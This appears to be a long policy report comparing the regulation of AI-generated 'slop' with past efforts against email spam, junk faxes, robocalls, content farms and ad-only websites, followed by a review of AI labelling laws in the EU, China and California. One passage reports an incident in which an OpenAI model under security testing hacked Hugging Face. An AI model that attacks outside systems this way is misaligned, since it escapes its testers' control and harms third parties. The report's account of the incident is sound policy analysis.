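The EU's 2002 directive on electronic privacy requires businesses to get consent before they send marketing email to individuals, except when they market similar products to existing customers. Australia's Spam Act, in force since April 2004, also requires consent but lets senders infer it from an existing relationship. Canada's law took effect in July 2014 and allows penalties of up to C$10 million for companies. It would also have let recipients sue from 2017, but the government suspended that part before it took effect.

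An opt-in rule makes violations easier to prove. Under CAN-SPAM, an honest first message to a million strangers is legal, so an investigator has to find deception, a missing opt-out or an ignored opt-out request. Under an opt-in rule, the sender has to show that the recipients agreed to be emailed. But the rule doesn't help investigators find a sender who hides behind hijacked computers. Kigerl supports an opt-in rule for the US but expects it mainly to reduce email from legitimate marketers.

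The best-known before-and-after figures are Canadian. The security company Cloudmark reported in 2015 that spam sent from Canada had fallen by 37% after the law took effect, and that Canadians were receiving 29% less email. The 29% drop includes legitimate email, so part of that drop probably came from businesses removing addresses for which they had no record of consent. Spam sent from Canada could also have fallen partly because spammers moved to servers abroad.

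Surveys from 2005 are another reason for caution. The FTC report cites a Canadian survey in which people believed they were getting less spam than a year earlier. Canada's opt-in law didn't take effect until nine years after that survey. A Finnish study found that spam was a nuisance but that its quantity was not a very serious problem, and Americans were becoming less annoyed by spam. Finland had an opt-in rule, the United States had an opt-out rule, and Canada had neither. Better filters could explain the improvement in all three countries.

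### How the law helped private filtering

A better argument for anti-spam law is that it helped private defences work. Email providers needed to be able to block messages without losing lawsuits to the senders. CAN-SPAM offered only limited help, because it leaves other laws to determine whether a provider's blocking policy is lawful. Marketers therefore can't use the Act to demand delivery, but it doesn't give providers immunity either.

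The stronger protection came from section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which shields online services that in good faith block material they consider objectionable. In 2008 a federal court relied on this section to dismiss a suit that e360, a marketing company, had brought against the internet provider Comcast for blocking its emails. American platforms that remove slop can use the same defence.

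CAN-SPAM also encouraged legitimate senders to identify themselves by banning false sender information and requiring a postal address. If honest marketers use their real names and spammers do not, a filter can treat a false name as a warning sign. The law supported filtering based on sender identity but could not replace it. Software can check a digital signature far more easily than a postal address, and the FTC itself concluded in 2005 that sender authentication, combined with records of each sender's reputation, was the most promising approach.

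### Comparing spam with slop

Email's history is a useful guide only if slop resembles spam in the ways that made filtering work. Some of the differences favour the platforms:

| Feature | Email spam | Slop in a feed | Is slop easier or harder to filter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses what users see | The sender picks the recipients | The platform picks the items | Easier |
| Profit for the carrier | Spam costs the provider money | Slop can earn the platform advertising revenue | Harder |
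| Consent | The recipient never agreed to the message | The user asked for recommendations in general | Harder |
| Recognising junk | Most people agree on the worst cases | People disagree about quality | Harder |
| Switching provider | Users can leave and still write to everyone | Users may lose contact with friends | Harder on social networks, less so on video feeds |
| Common standards | All providers use the same basic system | Each platform has its own | Harder between platforms, easier within one |

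The platforms' greatest advantage over email providers is that they can choose what to recommend. People expect an email provider to deliver their mail, but they don't expect a platform to recommend every upload to strangers. A platform can show a doubtful video to fewer people without deleting it, and if it makes a mistake, the creator's followers can still find the video. The creator may lose income, but no viewer misses a message meant for them. However, a platform that earns advertising revenue from slop may have little reason to recommend it less.

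Email's consent rules are also hard to apply to a feed. The nearest equivalent of an opt-in rule would be a feed that showed only accounts the user followed. It would remove most slop, but also every human creator the user had not yet discovered. Opting out of one account at a time would repeat the problem Coyne describes with unsubscribing, because a producer can open another account. A setting that excludes all AI content is more practical, but it also hides careful AI work and depends on the platform's ability to detect AI.

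Slop is harder to recognise than spam, partly because of how it makes money. An advertiser who sends spam usually needs the recipient to follow a link or buy something, which gives filters and investigators something to trace. A slop video can earn money just by being watched. However, platforms have an advantage over email providers because they can see everything an account uploads and where its payments go, while an email provider sees only the messages sent to its own users.

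Users can switch email providers and still write to anyone, although they have to tell people their new address. Social networks are harder to leave, but viewers don't need friends on a video feed and can keep several apps on one phone. If viewers dislike slop enough to switch, competition should therefore put more pressure on video feeds than on social networks to limit it.

Email providers can all use the same blocklists and check the same signatures because they share a common system. Provenance standards for AI content are a partial equivalent, but platforms often strip the data. Email postage failed partly because nearly everyone had to adopt it together, while a video platform could charge a fee for each upload without its rivals' cooperation. The technology journalist Jon Stokes, in *AI will make spam worse, but banning it is disastrous* (Blaze Media, 2023), also blames email postage's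 failure on the identity checks that people must pass before they can receive payments online, but a platform can already take payments. An upload fee would still deter some beginners, and a platform that wanted more uploads would have no reason to introduce one.

Platforms therefore have more power over slop than email providers had over spam, but less incentive to use it. This makes CAN-SPAM's poor record weaker evidence against regulating slop than it first appears. That law had to be enforced against senders who hid, and the FTC cited estimates that hijacked computers sent 60% to 80% of spam. A slop law could apply to a few large companies that already choose what to show and whom to pay, much as the FTC pursued the companies that paid for sexual spam. It would still need a workable definition of slop.

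### Whether rules would hamper the defenders

Another objection is that regulation slows the people who filter junk more than the people who make it. Stokes quotes a version of this argument by the writer Jon Askonas and the economist Samuel Hammond. Commercial AI companies forbid customers to send spam, so spammers have to use open models, which anyone can download and run. In 2023 open models were several steps behind the best commercial ones, so defenders had an advantage. Askonas and Hammond warned that rules that slowed defenders could remove this advantage, because spammers would ignore the rules. They still wanted regulation to keep powerful models from becoming open. Stokes rejected that and argued for making senders pay.

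The premise about open models is now out of date. CEPA, a think tank, describes an incident in which an OpenAI model undergoing security tests hacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. Hugging Face first tried a commercial model, but its safety restrictions got in the way, so Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to deal with the attack. The incident shows that restrictions can hamper defenders, but it concerned hacking, and CEPA blames the commercial model's own safeguards, not a law.

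The argument also applies less well to slop than to spam. Many slop producers use ordinary commercial tools and need a platform to pay them, so they can't ignore its rules as freely as a spammer with a botnet can ignore the law. A law would hamper filtering if it made platforms write an individual justification for every video they demoted, because staff would spend time on each case while the producer uploaded more. But if the law only required platforms to stop paying for mass-produced videos, their filters could work as before.

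## Junk calls, content farms and other floods

Email providers did more than lawmakers to control spam, though laws helped. Efforts against junk faxes and unwanted phone calls relied mainly on legislation. Google acted against content farms in its search results, and large advertisers acted against websites that existed only to show advertisements, though no law required them to. Institutions such as Wikipedia and the research archive arXiv earn nothing from advertising and have to deal with slop at their own expense.

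### Junk faxes

A traditional fax machine prints whatever arrives, so the recipient of a junk fax pays for the paper and ink and can't use the line while the fax comes in. Congress banned unsolicited fax advertisements in the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, a much stricter rule than it later chose for email. The Act also lets recipients sue for $500 per fax, or up to $1,500 if the sender broke the law knowingly.

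That right can make junk faxing unprofitable even if few people use it. Suppose an advertiser sends 100,000 faxes and earns 10 cents from each, or $10,000 in all. Twenty successful claims of $500 would take the whole sum, so only one recipient in 5,000 has to sue. The sender is also fairly easy to find, because an advertisement usually includes details of whom to pay.

Fax advertisers argued that the ban violated their freedom of speech. A lower court struck it down, but a federal appeals court upheld it in 2003 in *Missouri v. American Blast Fax*. Coyne explains that the government had a substantial interest in stopping advertisers from shifting their costs to consumers and interfering with private communication. She asks whether lawmakers could have used the same reasoning to ban spam. It would be harder to apply to slop, because viewers open the app themselves and lose only time on a dull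 video.

It is hard to tell how much the ban reduced junk faxes, because offices were also giving up their fax machines. In 2005, Congress relaxed the ban for faxes to existing customers.

### Unwanted calls

The 1991 Act also restricts robocalls, which play a recorded or artificial voice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), a non-emergency robocall to a mobile phone is generally illegal unless the recipient has agreed to it. In 2003 the government added the National Do Not Call Registry, a list of numbers that telemarketers must not call. People registered more than 10 million numbers in its first four days, and it held 258.5 million by September 2025, according to the FTC's *Biennial Report to Congress*. A company may still call people on the registry who bought from it in the past 18 months or made an enquiry in the past three months.

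Many legitimate callers evidently check the registry, since nearly 10,000 organisations subscribed to it in the 2025 financial year. Others ignore it, and internet calling has made it cheap to ring millions of people from anywhere in the world and display a false number. The FTC received about 63,000 robocall complaints a month in late 2009 and more than 375,000 a month in the 2017 financial year. The average fell to 92,000 a month in 2024, then rose to 133,000 in 2025.

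Murray, Tracy and Mela (2025) report in *Ringing in Our Fears 2025* that spam robocalls had reached a six-year high. The Independent gives the monthly averages as 2.56 billion in 2025 and 2.14 billion in 2024. Despite this increase, people were complaining far less than in 2017. Phone companies may be blocking or labelling many of these calls before anyone answers, or people may have stopped bothering to complain.

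Americans received 4.35 billion robocalls in July 2026, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026), using figures from the call-blocking company YouMail. About 2.13 billion were telemarketing or suspected scams, roughly the 2024 level if both counts use the same categories. Many of the others were legal, such as appointment reminders. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) put the total for the previous 12 months at 48.7 billion, the lowest 12-month total since November 2022. But monthly volume had risen by about 15% since October 2025.

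The law also requires phone companies to authenticate callers, whereas email providers began authenticating senders voluntarily. Under the TRACED Act of 2019, the phone company where a call starts must vouch for the caller's number with a digital signature, which the company delivering the call checks. The signature is lost if the call passes through older, non-internet equipment. BriefGlance's *Robocall Mitigation Gap Widens Between US Telecom Giants and Smaller Carriers* reports that 85% of traffic between the largest carriers carried a signature in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones. By late September of that year, only 44% of phone companies had fully installed the software, down from 47% in 2024, according to CBS News. A spammer can therefore get onto the network through a single careless small carrier. As with email, a valid signature shows only where a call came from, so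 unwanted calls can carry one too.

Fines have been a weak deterrent. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, can impose them but must ask the Justice Department to collect them in court. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department actively pursued two of the nine cases the FCC referred between January 2018 and November 2023. One company that had helped callers make billions of illegal robocalls agreed to a $10 million penalty in 2024, but did not have to pay because it had no money. The Federal Trade Commission has collected nearly $400 million from telemarketers since 2003, or about $18 million a year, which is roughly what it now earns by charging businesses for access to the Do Not Call registry.

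Regulators have since put more pressure on the phone companies that carry the calls. The FCC removed more than 1,300 of them from a database of approved providers, which effectively cut them off from the US network. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the agency voted in November 2026 to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers. A bill in Congress would make providers post a bond before they could operate, so there would be some money to collect. But in March 2024 a judge used section 230, which also protects companies that filter spam, to dismiss an FTC case against an internet calling provider.

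Government has helped private filtering too. The FTC offered a $50,000 prize in 2012 for a way to block robocalls, and one winner, Nomorobo, was on sale within six months of winning. Nomorobo reports blocking nearly 4.1 billion calls since then, slightly fewer than the number of robocalls Americans now receive in a month. The FTC also publishes complaint data daily, and several call-blocking companies say this data has improved their filters.

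The same Act gives recipients of faxes and robocalls a right to sue. A $500 claim is worth pursuing against a local business whose name is on the fax. It is worth very little against a caller abroad who displays a false number, and the Congressional Research Service cites research suggesting that a large share of illegal robocalls, perhaps most, start overseas. Slop producers are also often abroad and can use false names, so a right to sue them would probably be worth little too.

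### Content farms in search results

The best-known content farm before AI was Demand Media, which owned the how-to site eHow. *After One-Click Video* describes how it worked. Software found search terms that advertisers paid a lot for, and the company paid freelancers $15 to $20 for each matching article or video. It published more than 4,000 of these a day, at a daily cost of at least $60,000, and relied heavily on Google for readers.

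In February 2011 Google changed its ranking to push such sites down. The change, later known as Panda, affected about 11.8% of searches in the United States. Google had asked human raters whether they would trust the information on particular sites, and built software to predict their answers. It had also just released a browser tool that let people hide sites they disliked, which gave it an independent check on the result. Amit Singhal and Matt Cutts, the engineers who announced the change, wrote that the new ranking dealt with 84% of the few dozen sites people hid most, even though they had not used the tool's data.

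Demand Media had gone public a month earlier, at a value of well over $1 billion. Its traffic and share price fell over the following years, and it moved into other businesses, such as online art sales. It renamed itself Leaf Group in 2017 and sold itself in 2021 for about $320 million. Google's ranking was probably not the only cause of the decline, since readers were also moving to social media.

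This is some of the best evidence for the third premise of the market argument, because many of the content farms Google acted against earned it money by carrying advertisements it had supplied. But Google earned far more from advertisements beside its own search results, and people who kept landing on useless pages might have tried another search engine. YouTube is in a different position, because the slop video and the advertisement appear on the same service, and a viewer who enjoys the video, unlike a searcher who lands on a useless page, has no reason to complain.

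Panda also worked partly because articles still cost money to write. If a page earns $10 per 1,000 visits, a $20 article needs 2,000 visits to pay for itself, and losing most of its search traffic can make it unprofitable. An AI article that costs two cents needs only two visits. Its producer can also abandon a penalised site and start another, which Demand Media could not do as easily with a brand like eHow.

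Some operators now buy sites that already have a reputation. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites and Turns Them Into AI-Powered*, describe Brown Brothers Media, which took over failing news sites and filled them with AI articles. An established site presumably keeps some of its readers and its standing with search engines. The company stopped publishing in September 2026 after the journalists investigated it, although they said the halt might be temporary.

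### Websites built only to carry advertisements

Other sites depend less on search and more on the way companies buy advertising. When someone opens a web page, software offers the advertising space to many buyers at once and sells it before the page finishes loading. The buyer chooses a budget and an audience but rarely the individual sites. The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), which represents large American advertisers, examined $123 million that 21 of its members spent this way between September 2022 and January 2023. ANA (2023) found that the average campaign ran on 44,000 websites, although a few hundred could have reached most of the intended audience.

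The same study found that "made for advertising" sites, which are usually full of poor articles, pop-ups and autoplaying videos, received 21% of the advertisements and 15% of the spending. These figures imply that advertisements cost about a third less there than elsewhere. Many advertisers judged a campaign by how cheaply it bought views, so these sites seemed like good value.

The ANA urged its members to exclude them, and spending fell quickly:

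| Period | Share of spending on made-for-advertising sites | Advertisers supplying data |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 to January 2023 | 15% | 21 |
| January to May 2024 | 4% | 11 |
| April to June 2025 | 0.8% | 21 |
| July to September 2025 | 0.39% | 21 |
| January to March 2026 | 1.1% | 66 |

The later figures come from MediaPost's *Yippee-Ki-Yay, MFA* (2024), Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*, ANA (2025) and ANA (2026), and the number of advertisers from 2025 on comes from ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026). The figures are not fully consistent, as the 2026 release puts the share at between 0.4% and 0.6% throughout 2025. More importantly, the advertisers in these studies volunteer and are probably more careful than most. Even so, Digiday reports that some of them were still spending up to 28.7% of their budgets on such sites in 2025.

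The decline is still the clearest success for market correction among these cases, and no law required it. The buyers were paying for something of little use to them, and they could stop once they had data on where their money went. Viewers of a free video can't do this because they aren't paying.

The increase in 2026 may partly reflect new participants, since the number of advertisers supplying data rose from 35 to 66 that quarter. If the original 35 had stayed at 0.4% and every advertiser counted equally, the 31 newcomers would have needed to average about 1.9% to produce the whole rise. The ANA instead names AI slop as a growing type of made-for-advertising site. Fiducia's *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), the second-quarter announcement, doesn't include a figure showing whether the rise continued.

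A separate analysis, Trustworthy Accountability Group's *TAG/ANA/FIDUCIA ANALYSIS QUANTIFIES LEVEL OF “AI SLOP” IN DIGITAL ADVERTISING SUPPLY CHAIN* (2026), measures slop directly and estimates that it receives between 1.3% and 2.4% of automated ad spending on the open web. The lower figure comes from software that examined individual pages, with people checking what it flagged, and the higher one from classifying whole domains. The definition is based on quality, so it excludes AI-assisted articles that a person has edited and useful automatic summaries such as sports results. If those shares held across the $88 billion market the ANA described in 2023, slop would receive between $1.1 billion and $2.1 billion a year.

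Slop sites also did well on the measures that advertisers use to avoid bad sites. Only 0.05% of their traffic was fake, compared with 0.32% on clean sites, and slightly more of their advertisements were visible on screen. Adjusted for these measures, the price per 1,000 views was $7.08 on slop sites and $6.15 on clean ones. The measures cover whether a real person could see an advertisement, but not whether the article beside it was worth reading. As more advertisers rely on them, producers have more reason to build sites that pass.

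The Trustworthy Accountability Group found other signs that work better. About 30% of slop sites used recognisable templates, 25 times the rate among clean sites, and established publishers carried almost no slop. An advertiser could avoid most slop by sticking to publishers it knows, but small, honest sites would lose income too. The share of spending that went to slop ranged from 0.11% to 13.84% across advertisers, so some already avoid nearly all of it.

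Meanwhile the number of sites keeps growing. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had identified 3,006 AI content farms in 16 languages by March 2026. Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, count a site only if it meets four conditions:

- AI clearly produces a substantial part of its content.
- There is strong evidence that nobody properly checks the articles.
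- An average reader could take it for the work of human journalists.
- It does not clearly disclose its use of AI.

The Decoder reports that the total had doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Doubling to 3,006 in a year means an average of about 125 a month, so either growth had accelerated or NewsGuard had become better at finding the sites. NewsGuard (2026) announced that month that it had just begun using Pangram's detector for a service that alerts advertisers, so better detection probably explains some of the increase. NewsGuard also benefits commercially from a large number.

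Its total is still far too low as an estimate of all such sites. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports more than 15,000 in French alone, and the Trustworthy Accountability Group's analysis covered 11,552 slop domains. The number of these sites can grow even while careful advertisers leave, because they cost so little to run that they can survive on very few readers.

### Institutions with no advertising income

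arXiv, a free archive where researchers post papers, usually before peer review, gains nothing from a poor submission and has to pay for moderating it. On 1 October 2026 it limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), calls the cap a stopgap and complains of more "thin papers of narrow scope". Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September.

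Submissions rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026). That was a 4.4% increase in a month, and about 3% a month is enough to double submissions in two years, so there is no sign yet of a slowdown. One month is a short test, though, and submissions might have risen even more without the cap. The cap also affects only people who would otherwise have submitted three or more papers, and co-authors could share the submissions between them. A cap means moderators don't have to decide which papers are slop, but it treats productive and careless researchers alike.

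In August 2025, volunteers at the English-language Wikipedia adopted a more selective rule, which lets administrators delete some AI-written articles at once. Deleting an article normally involves about a week of discussion, which takes editors far more time than the author spent generating it. To be deleted under the new rule, an article must contain signs that no person reviewed it, such as a chatbot's remarks to its user or references to works that do not exist. This avoids much of the trouble with AI detectors, because editors don't have to prove that a machine wrote the text. But an author can evade the rule by removing the chatbot's remarks and checking that the references exist, even if the article is still bad.

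Some software projects had a further problem, because they offered to pay outsiders who reported security flaws, and the money attracted junk reports. The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program built into a vast number of devices, closed their bug-reward scheme at the end of January 2026. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that more than 15% of reports had once described real flaws, but fewer than 5% did in 2025. Maintainers therefore had to read at least 20 reports to find one real flaw, up from about seven.

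Ending the rewards removed the reason to send reports in bulk, but honest researchers lost their reward too. By spring 2026, Stenberg said there was less slop but a large number of reports, many of them good. The change may have helped, but AI tools had also become much better at finding flaws. The maintainers still had a heavy workload, even when the reports were worth reading.

Other institutions have temporarily refused some or all submissions. *After One-Click Video* notes that the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* blocked more than 500 machine-written stories in the first 20 days of February 2023, then closed to submissions because its editors could not keep up. The programmers' site Stack Overflow had banned AI-written answers two months earlier, partly because its moderators were overwhelmed.

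These institutions all acted without being legally required to, which supports the view that advertising income helps explain why some platforms are slower. But identifying slop still took considerable effort. Several institutions chose rules that also shut out honest contributors, and newcomers without a reputation had the most to lose.

### Conditions that went with success

The largest measured fall came where buyers could stop paying. Efforts made the least progress when senders could hide, and an enforceable right helped little unless people could find the sender and the sender had money. A single gatekeeper did not guarantee progress either, as arXiv's first month shows. This comparison covers only a few cases and relies on several rough judgments, so it cannot show which condition mattered most. Large video platforms have two of the same advantages because they are gatekeepers and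 control payments, but they have less financial reason to use them than the advertisers had.

| Case | Concentrated gatekeeper | Traceable sender | Payment that could be cut off | Enforceable right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junk faxes | No | Usually | No | Yes, recipients can sue | Unclear, because faxing itself declined |
| Robocalls | Partly: a few large carriers and thousands of small ones | Often not | Rarely | Yes, but of little use against hidden callers | More than 4 billion a month in mid-2026 |
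| Content farms in search | Yes, Google | Yes, by website | Indirectly, by cutting traffic | No | Demand Media declined, but AI revived the model |
| Made-for-advertising sites | No, but large buyers acted together | Yes, by website | Yes | No | From 15% of participants' spending to 0.39%, then 1.1% |
| arXiv | Yes | Yes, by account | No payment involved | No | Submissions rose in the first month |
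| Wikipedia | Yes | Partly | No payment involved | No | Faster deletion, with an unknown effect on supply |
| curl's bug rewards | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Less slop, but AI tools also improved |

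## Laws that require AI content to be labelled

Labels are the most common legal response to AI content, and 22 US states once tried a similar approach to spam. They can appeal to both sides of the argument about slop, because a labelling law bans nothing and does not require officials to judge quality. By giving viewers information they lack, the law would make slop easier to identify, which is the second premise of the market argument. The market would then filter it out through viewers' choices.

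Labelling laws reduce views of slop only if slop is labelled, viewers notice the labels, and enough of those viewers then choose something else. Suppose half of all slop views are of labelled videos, half of those viewers notice the label, and 30% of those who notice skip the video. Slop then loses 7.5% of its views (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3). A producer who needs 250 views per video to break even would have to make videos that would get about 270 views without labels. A law can increase how much slop is labelled and how many viewers notice, but it has little influence on how many then skip the video. In the news experiment described earlier, labels made no clear difference to demand.

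Labels would have more effect if viewers could use them to exclude AI content from their feeds. *Platforms label AI content but lack filters to hide it*, AI Directory's summary of an article from The Verge, reports that YouTube, Instagram and TikTok have added labels but given users no easy way to filter out labelled content.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and creates two duties that affect slop. Companies that provide generative AI tools must put a machine-readable mark in the output. People and organisations that use AI professionally must visibly label deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, gave companies until 2 December to start marking the output of tools already on sale. That deadline has just passed.

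The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain who has to label what. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the law's meaning. Under the guidelines, content can count as a deepfake even if the person or event it shows is invented, as long as it is realistic enough to mislead people. Purely personal use is exempt, but regular income makes the use professional. Producers outside the EU are covered if they post deepfakes on the open internet. Someone in Burkina Faso who regularly earned money by posting realistic AI videos of fictional coups in Paris there would therefore have to label them.

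The cartoon about the unfaithful cat would probably need no visible label, because the guidelines exclude scenes that defy nature and could not mislead anyone, such as elephants driving cars or mice arguing about cheese. The tool that made it would still have to add its hidden mark. AI fantasy novels are also exempt from visible labels. A self-published AI book on climate change needs one unless someone competent has reviewed it. A travel guide would probably not need one unless it dealt with a subject such as public health.

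The exemption for reviewed text comes closest to addressing slop. A publisher can leave off the label if a person has reviewed the substance of the text, including its facts, and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. The publisher should also make the responsible person's or organisation's contact details public. If AI makes substantive changes after the review, the exemption no longer applies. The rule therefore treats checked and unchecked AI articles differently even when both are accurate, as Willison's definition of slop does. But it covers only text on matters of public interest, and a content farm could invent an editor because readers can't see whether the check took place.

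Platforms that only distribute other people's content have no duty under Article 50. The Commission "strongly encouraged" them to preserve marks and help users recognise AI content. The EU's Digital Services Act mentions prominent labels as one way for the largest online services to reduce risks to society, but lets them choose other measures.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, it is the lower of the two. A slop business with an annual turnover of €50,000 could therefore be fined at most €1,500, which it might recover in under two weeks.

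A voluntary code of practice gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law, but they have to show regulators how they do so. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the section on marking, 219 the section on visible labels, and 56 both. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the marking section. Those that signed the labelling section include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and many advertising agencies, which already had a reputation to protect. The list does not include xAI, whose Grok Imagine has made billions of videos, or the AI music company Suno.

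### China and the United States

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover platforms as well as AI companies. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025) explains that they require both explicit labels, which people can see or hear, and implicit labels, stored in the file's data. Platforms must check uploads for implicit labels and tell viewers when they find one. If there is no implicit label but the uploader declares the use of AI, the platform marks the item as possibly AI-made. If the platform finds only other traces of AI, it marks the item as suspected.

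Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* (2026) reports that US states have moved first while federal action has been limited. California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI companies to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and to offer a free detection tool. Amendments passed in 2025 delayed these duties until August 2026 and added duties for large platforms. From January 2027, platforms must check uploads for standard provenance data, show users what it reveals about the content's origin, and avoid knowingly removing it. Earlier audits suggest that these platform duties would fill an important gap.

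| Law | Applies from | Who must act | Main exceptions | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, hidden marks | August 2026, or December for older tools | Companies that provide AI tools | Routine editing help and minor changes | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU, visible labels | August 2026 | Professional users of AI | Obvious fantasy and reviewed text, with lighter rules for art and satire | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
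| China's labelling rules | September 2025 | AI companies, platforms and uploaders | An AI company may omit the visible label if the user agrees to take responsibility for labelling | Set by other laws |
| California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025 | August 2026, or January 2027 for platforms | AI companies with over 1 million monthly users, and large platforms | Text | $5,000 per violation per day |

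Other state measures concern advertising. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes a bill that would require a disclosure when an advertisement prominently features an AI-generated person who doesn't exist. The bill was awaiting the governor's decision in mid-September. New York passed a similar law in 2025, though it doesn't cover audio advertisements. *Pennsylvania Passes Bill Requiring Disclosure Of Misleading AI In Ads* (MediaPost, 2026) reports on a narrower October bill, which would require disclosure only if the AI material misleads consumers about what an advertiser is selling.

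Nearly all of these rules concern where content came from or whether it deceives people, not its quality. An AI video that took a year to make needs the same hidden mark as one made in a minute. Only the EU's exemption for reviewed text depends on how much care someone took.

China has acted directly against poor-quality AI content, through a campaign rather than its labelling rules. Yicai Global's *China Launches Campaign to Rectify Improper AI Content Production* (2026) reports that the targets of the four-month campaign, announced at the end of April, included the distortion of traditional culture and low-grade AI content, or "digital swill", with faults such as muddled logic. A government could pursue slop this way without relying on labels, but officials would have to decide what counts as muddled, and they could use that power against work they dislike for other reasons.

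### Whether platforms label known AI files

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested the labelling systems of five large platforms by posting 516 AI-generated images and videos. It reported in October 2025 that the platforms had correctly labelled only 169 of the posts (33%).

In March 2026, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* repeated the test with more than 200 files made using tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI:

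| Platform | Share of AI files labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

The results depended partly on which company's tool had made the file. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every OpenAI file correctly, so these platforms can label AI content reliably when they recognise the mark. Both audits took place before Article 50 applied, and neither tested ways a slop producer might avoid a label, such as removing the data before uploading.

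AI companies seem to be doing better than platforms at labelling. *Drowning in AI Slop*, a September 2026 audit of labelling under EU law, recorded the marks in each test file before uploading it to social media. It lists nine files, made with tools from Meta, CapCut, Grok, Google, Adobe, OpenAI and Runway, that all contained a machine-readable sign of AI in their metadata. Only two of the nine had a visible watermark, so most viewers would depend on the platform to tell them the content was AI-generated.

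Meta's case shows the resulting gap in EU law. Meta has signed the section of the code that covers marking content made with its AI tools, but Article 50 does not require Instagram to show viewers a label when it receives a marked file from someone else. A company can therefore meet its marking duty while most people who see the images learn nothing from the mark.

Viewers who want to check a file themselves may also struggle. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detection tools from 13 companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one of the tools it found. Many of those companies still had until December to comply with the EU rules. Efforts to mark text are at an earlier stage. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported only that August that Anthropic had set out how it would mark its Claude models' text.

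### The EU's record of platform decisions

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain many of their decisions to restrict content, and the EU collects these explanations in a public database. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) examined about 153.1 million entries on synthetic media, submitted between September 2023 and April 2026. Platforms reported removing content in 129.8 million of them (85%) and showing it to fewer people in 19.1 million (12%). They reported adding a label in only 1.4 million (less than 1%).

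The database can't show that platforms remove AI content and rarely label it. Sekwenz warns that an entry in the synthetic media category does not mean a platform acted because the content was synthetic. For example, a platform might have removed an AI image because it was part of a scam. The database also counts decisions rather than separate items, and most labels may never appear in it. TikTok's 3 billion automatic labels worldwide are about 2,000 times the database's total for labels.

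Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, also account for almost 98% of the entries, so a change in how Meta classifies its decisions could greatly alter the totals. The database is more informative about who starts the process. Platforms acted on their own initiative in 98% of cases, and notices from users and official reporting organisations made up a very small share. A law that relied on viewers to report unlabelled content would therefore depend on user reports, which currently play almost no part.

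### Enforcement in China

China has enforced its labelling rules for longer than the EU and has announced results from a campaign against unlabelled content. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) reports that by February, regulators had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items. The campaign's targets included accounts that used AI to invent stories or impersonate public figures, so many of the cases involved deception as well as a missing label.

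According to Yicai Global (2026), regulators also removed more than 520,000 misleading or poorly labelled short videos between January and May, and told 12 major platforms to test and improve their labelling tools. The OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that a nationwide campaign against harmful AI content removed or penalised more than 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps. These totals probably overlap, so they cannot simply be added together.

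The Chinese government has also acted against AI companies for failing to label AI-generated content. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) names the video editor CapCut and two other apps that broke the rules. The measures included warnings, orders to fix the problem and penalties for the individuals responsible, according to China Daily (2026).

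This shows that a determined government can enforce a labelling law on a large scale, but not that viewers in China now see less slop, or even that most AI content carries a label. If the 543,000 unlabelled items that regulators removed came from a total of 600,000, compliance would be close to complete, but if the total was 60 million, they removed less than 1%. Repeating Indicator's test on Chinese platforms would help show which is closer to the truth. China's government also has more direct control over platforms than democratic governments do, so its results might not carry over to democracies.

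### Whether careless producers would comply

Critics of labelling laws often argue that honest people will label their work and spammers will not. Suppose a platform has 500 careful AI videos and 500 slop videos, and that careful creators label 80% of theirs while slop producers label 20%. A viewer who hides all labelled videos loses 400 careful ones and only 100 slop ones, so slop's share of the AI videos left in the feed rises from 50% to 80%.

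Hidden marks are a partial answer because the AI company adds them, not the uploader. If platforms read the marks and labelled 90% of both groups, the same viewer would avoid 450 slop videos but also miss 450 careful ones. The EU rules also cover openly available AI tools, though people who run these themselves can often omit the marks.

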